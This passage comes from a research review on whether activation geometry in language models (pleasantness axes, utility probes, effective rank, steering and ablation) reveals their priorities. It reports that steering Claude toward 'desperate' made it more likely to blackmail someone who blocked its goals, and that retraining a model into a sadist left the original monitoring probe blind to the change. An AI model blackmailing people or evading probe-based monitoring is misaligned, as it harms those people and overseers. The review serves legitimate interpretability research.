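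How closely the first component matches human pleasantness ratings depends partly on the layer. In Gemma, the component explained 43% of the variance at layer 10, about 27% in layers 27 to 34, and about 42% at the last layer. Its correlation with the ratings was only about 0.45 to 0.55 in the early layers, so it explained the most variance where it matched pleasantness less well. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of depth varies by model. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B, where it emerged only at middle depth, and at 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, where it was strong early and collapsed later.

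Since a base model has the axis, assistant training isn't needed to create it. The axis most likely comes from the language itself. Hollowell averaged Gemma's fixed input vectors for the words in each story, before any layer had processed them. The first component of these averages explained 23.1% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings. In the 1950s, psychologists found that evaluation, roughly good versus bad, was the leading dimension in people's judgments of what words mean. The share in Claude is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's training made pleasantness a priority.

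Assistant training could still change how a model uses an existing axis. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after that training, using directions taken from the trained assistant for both versions. Hollowell reports that the two versions' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral scenarios and 0.67 on challenging ones, so training had changed how strongly the model used these directions, especially in difficult situations. We can't tell from Gemma how much of the axis's role in Claude comes from training, because the two models also differ in developer, architecture and data.

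Steering shows the link to behaviour more directly. Adding the vector for "desperate" made Claude more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely. These two emotions lie at opposite ends of the pleasantness axis, so pleasantness alone can't explain the effect. Williams points out that Sofroniew and colleagues never steered along the axis itself, so their study doesn't show how much it affects Claude's choices.

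It would also be unclear whose feelings were involved. Claude has one set of emotion directions for the current speaker and another for the other party, and it uses the same two sets whether the assistant is the speaker or the other party. The same "afraid" vector can be active because a user is frightened or because the assistant's next reply will sound frightened. Vector length is no better a guide. In Gemma, words such as "troubled" and "distressed" had the shortest vectors, while "playful", "kind" and "hysterical" were among the longest, and Hollowell explicitly declines to interpret length as importance.

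### Starting from the choices

The component with the most variance sometimes tracks a model's decisions. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave a model 175 statements about values and asked it to support or oppose each one. The first principal component of its activations became more closely correlated with the decision in later layers, where the correlation was high and stable. However, the verdict was one of the main things that varied, because every prompt asked for one and the researchers had balanced the statements so that the model would support about half of them. The component separates support from opposition but gives no ranking of the values that led to either.

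Gilg and colleagues started instead from a model's choices and looked for the geometry behind them. They showed the model two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000, and let it choose which one to complete. The tasks ranged from everyday requests and mathematics to requests for harmful help. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses the task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. For topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

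Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects choices by adding it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracting it from the activations for the other. In Gemma, doing this with a vector 6% as long as the average activation raised the probability of choosing the task with the added vector to 0.99, and reversing the signs lowered it to 0.01. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

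When the direction was deleted from every token, Gemma still made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction disturbed the choices more, leaving between 75% and 96% of them unchanged. Ablation therefore suggests that the model hardly needs the direction, whereas steering suggests that it controls nearly everything. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the model spreads the calculation over many directions, so pushing hard on one can decide the outcome even though the others suffice without it.

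A direction can also predict choices well but have little influence over them. The probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma at the layers the researchers compared, but steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used just ten pairs of tasks, and steering at a single layer may work less well in a mixture-of-experts model like Qwen.

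### One axis, opposite preferences

Gilg and colleagues also instructed Gemma to play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" character who enjoys causing harm. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's. The assistant's probe still made predictions for the evil character that had a correlation of +0.24 with that character's own utilities. If the probe had simply reproduced the assistant's preferences, this correlation would also have been negative.

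The same direction thus partly tracked opposite preferences. The probe scored a completed harmful task 4.52 lower than a harmless task on the same topic when the task appeared in the assistant's conversation, but 1.15 higher under the evil character. A probe trained on another model's text embeddings also scored harmless tasks higher under the assistant, but under the evil character this gap shrank without reversing. The subject matter of the texts therefore does not fully explain the change in Gemma.

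This is good evidence that a task's position along a suitable direction can carry information about priorities. The direction alone doesn't, because the two characters share it but place different tasks at its upper end. The researchers also found the direction by fitting a probe to thousands of choices, and nothing about its length or variance had identified it beforehand.

### When training changes what is rewarded

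Changing what a model is rewarded for and then looking at its geometry comes closest to changing its priorities on purpose. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through three stages of further training. They measured its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions its activations make use of:

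effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal component i. For the French texts and Mondays at the start, with shares of 80% and 20%, the effective rank is 1.65. With equal shares it would be 2.

Effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers, and again while it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. After this stage, the model solved more contest problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The researchers suggest that the training had concentrated the model on rewarded answers and reduced the variety of its answers.

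The kind of training clearly affects the overall geometry, but effective rank doesn't show which concepts gained variance. If Monday had 80% of the variance and French 20%, the effective rank would still be 1.65. It can also change while the objective stays the same. Li and colleagues found that it fell, rose and fell again during pretraining, when the models only predicted the next token. In a small model that reproduced this pattern, the final drop disappeared when all tokens were equally common.

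In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to navigate a maze of emoji. They chose emoji with no pleasant or unpleasant associations, then rewarded the model for reaching one and penalised it for reaching another. After training, the vectors for the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions and fell on opposite sides of the pleasantness axis, although their alignment with that axis was weak (cosine 0.12). The corresponding vectors showed no such division before training.

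In this experiment, the researchers set what was good and bad, and the model's geometry came to reflect it. Adding the penalty vector made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and more likely to abandon its own reasoning. It had these effects even in a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so the reward had apparently linked the emoji to an axis that already existed. Williams objects that an estimate of how well a task is going would explain these effects at least as well as a motive to seek or avoid something. The experiment also distinguishes only reward from penalty. Testing a finer ranking would require giving many symbols different rewards and comparing their order along the axis with the order in which the model chooses them.

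Gilg and colleagues measured choices after deliberately changing a model's preferences. They trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, using 1,485 examples, and it then chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. A new probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.71, but the original assistant's probe, which had worked almost perfectly before the retraining, had a correlation of −0.10. Anyone who kept monitoring the original direction would have missed the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a probe trained on the ordinary model still worked to some extent on all eleven versions trained to have different characters. Whether a direction keeps its meaning after training evidently depends on the model, the training or both.

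### How a feature can keep its room and lose its influence

*Putting a Face to Forgetting*, by Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), explains how a direction can stop working. It analyses networks that learn one task after another and often forget the earlier ones. In its simplest model, the output is

ŷ = wᵀΦf

where f lists the feature values, the columns of Φ are the feature directions, and w is the readout for the task. The influence of feature i on the output is the dot product w·φᵢ, with φᵢ its direction. Training on a new task can rotate φᵢ or change its length, while the old readout stays as it was.

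If new training rotates both the French direction (0.8, 0.6) and the Monday direction (−0.6, 0.8) by 90°, they stay at right angles, so each still has a capacity of 1. French now points along (−0.6, 0.8), the old Monday direction. A later layer that still uses the old Monday readout will respond to French texts as if they were about Mondays, and the old French readout will not respond to French at all. The capacities, lengths and angles would be the same before and after the rotation.

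The model of Masip and colleagues also predicts which features change. If the new task never activates a feature, errors on that task don't change the feature's vector, although weight decay can slowly shrink it. The damage is greatest when both tasks use a feature but need it to have opposite effects. A vector that shrinks during further training may therefore belong to a concern that was absent from the new data. Conversely, training that reverses a model's response to a concern may leave the concern with as much room as before.

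### How to test a geometric ranking

A proper test of whether concepts with more variance, or more room, have higher priority has several parts. Published studies have carried out most of them, but on different questions and models.

1. Fix the measure, the layer and the list of concepts before looking at any choices. Hollowell did this for emotions by taking over the list of 171 words and the relative depth of the layer from the earlier study, and did not tune them to improve the match. Gilg and colleagues chose the layer for steering with a separate set of pairs, but settled on the range of steering strengths after seeing the main results.

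2. Measure choices in which the concerns conflict, and present every pair in both orders. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini chose between actions that favoured different values. Its preferences were close to 50%, and in most cases it picked whichever option came first. Gilg and colleagues randomised the order, and their experiments show why this matters. When they copied the activation at the end of a prompt into the same prompt with the tasks swapped, the choice flipped about 84% of the time in one set of tests. It still flipped 31% of the time when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so part of what the model had stored was a position rather than a preference.

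3. Ablate and steer each concept, and record how much the choices change. The two methods can disagree completely, as they did in Gemma, so a test needs both. It should also match the size of each push to the concept's normal range, because equal pushes favour features with small signals.

4. Compare the ranking from the geometry with the ranking from the choices. This takes many concepts. Five can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders match a given ranking either exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped. A ranking with no connection to the choices would therefore come that close about 4% of the time. The geometry should also predict choices better than simpler measures, such as how often each concept occurs in the training text.

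5. Repeat everything with other prompts and with models trained from different random starting points. Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks, and the new directions had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original. They also tried different characters and a second model, but not several training runs of the same model.

None of these studies ranked a set of competing concerns by their geometry and then compared that order with the model's choices. Rane and colleagues came closest in their work on skin-cancer detectors, where a shortcut's share of the variance rose with its contribution to accuracy, but that result concerned a single feature in the model's final scores.

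Li and colleagues made a related comparison using a test of science knowledge. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers removed the ten directions with the most variance from its activations, it answered 84.9% correctly. When they kept only those ten, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Five other models showed the same pattern. The questions were factual, so the result isn't direct evidence about values, but ranking directions by variance would have put the most dispensable ones first.
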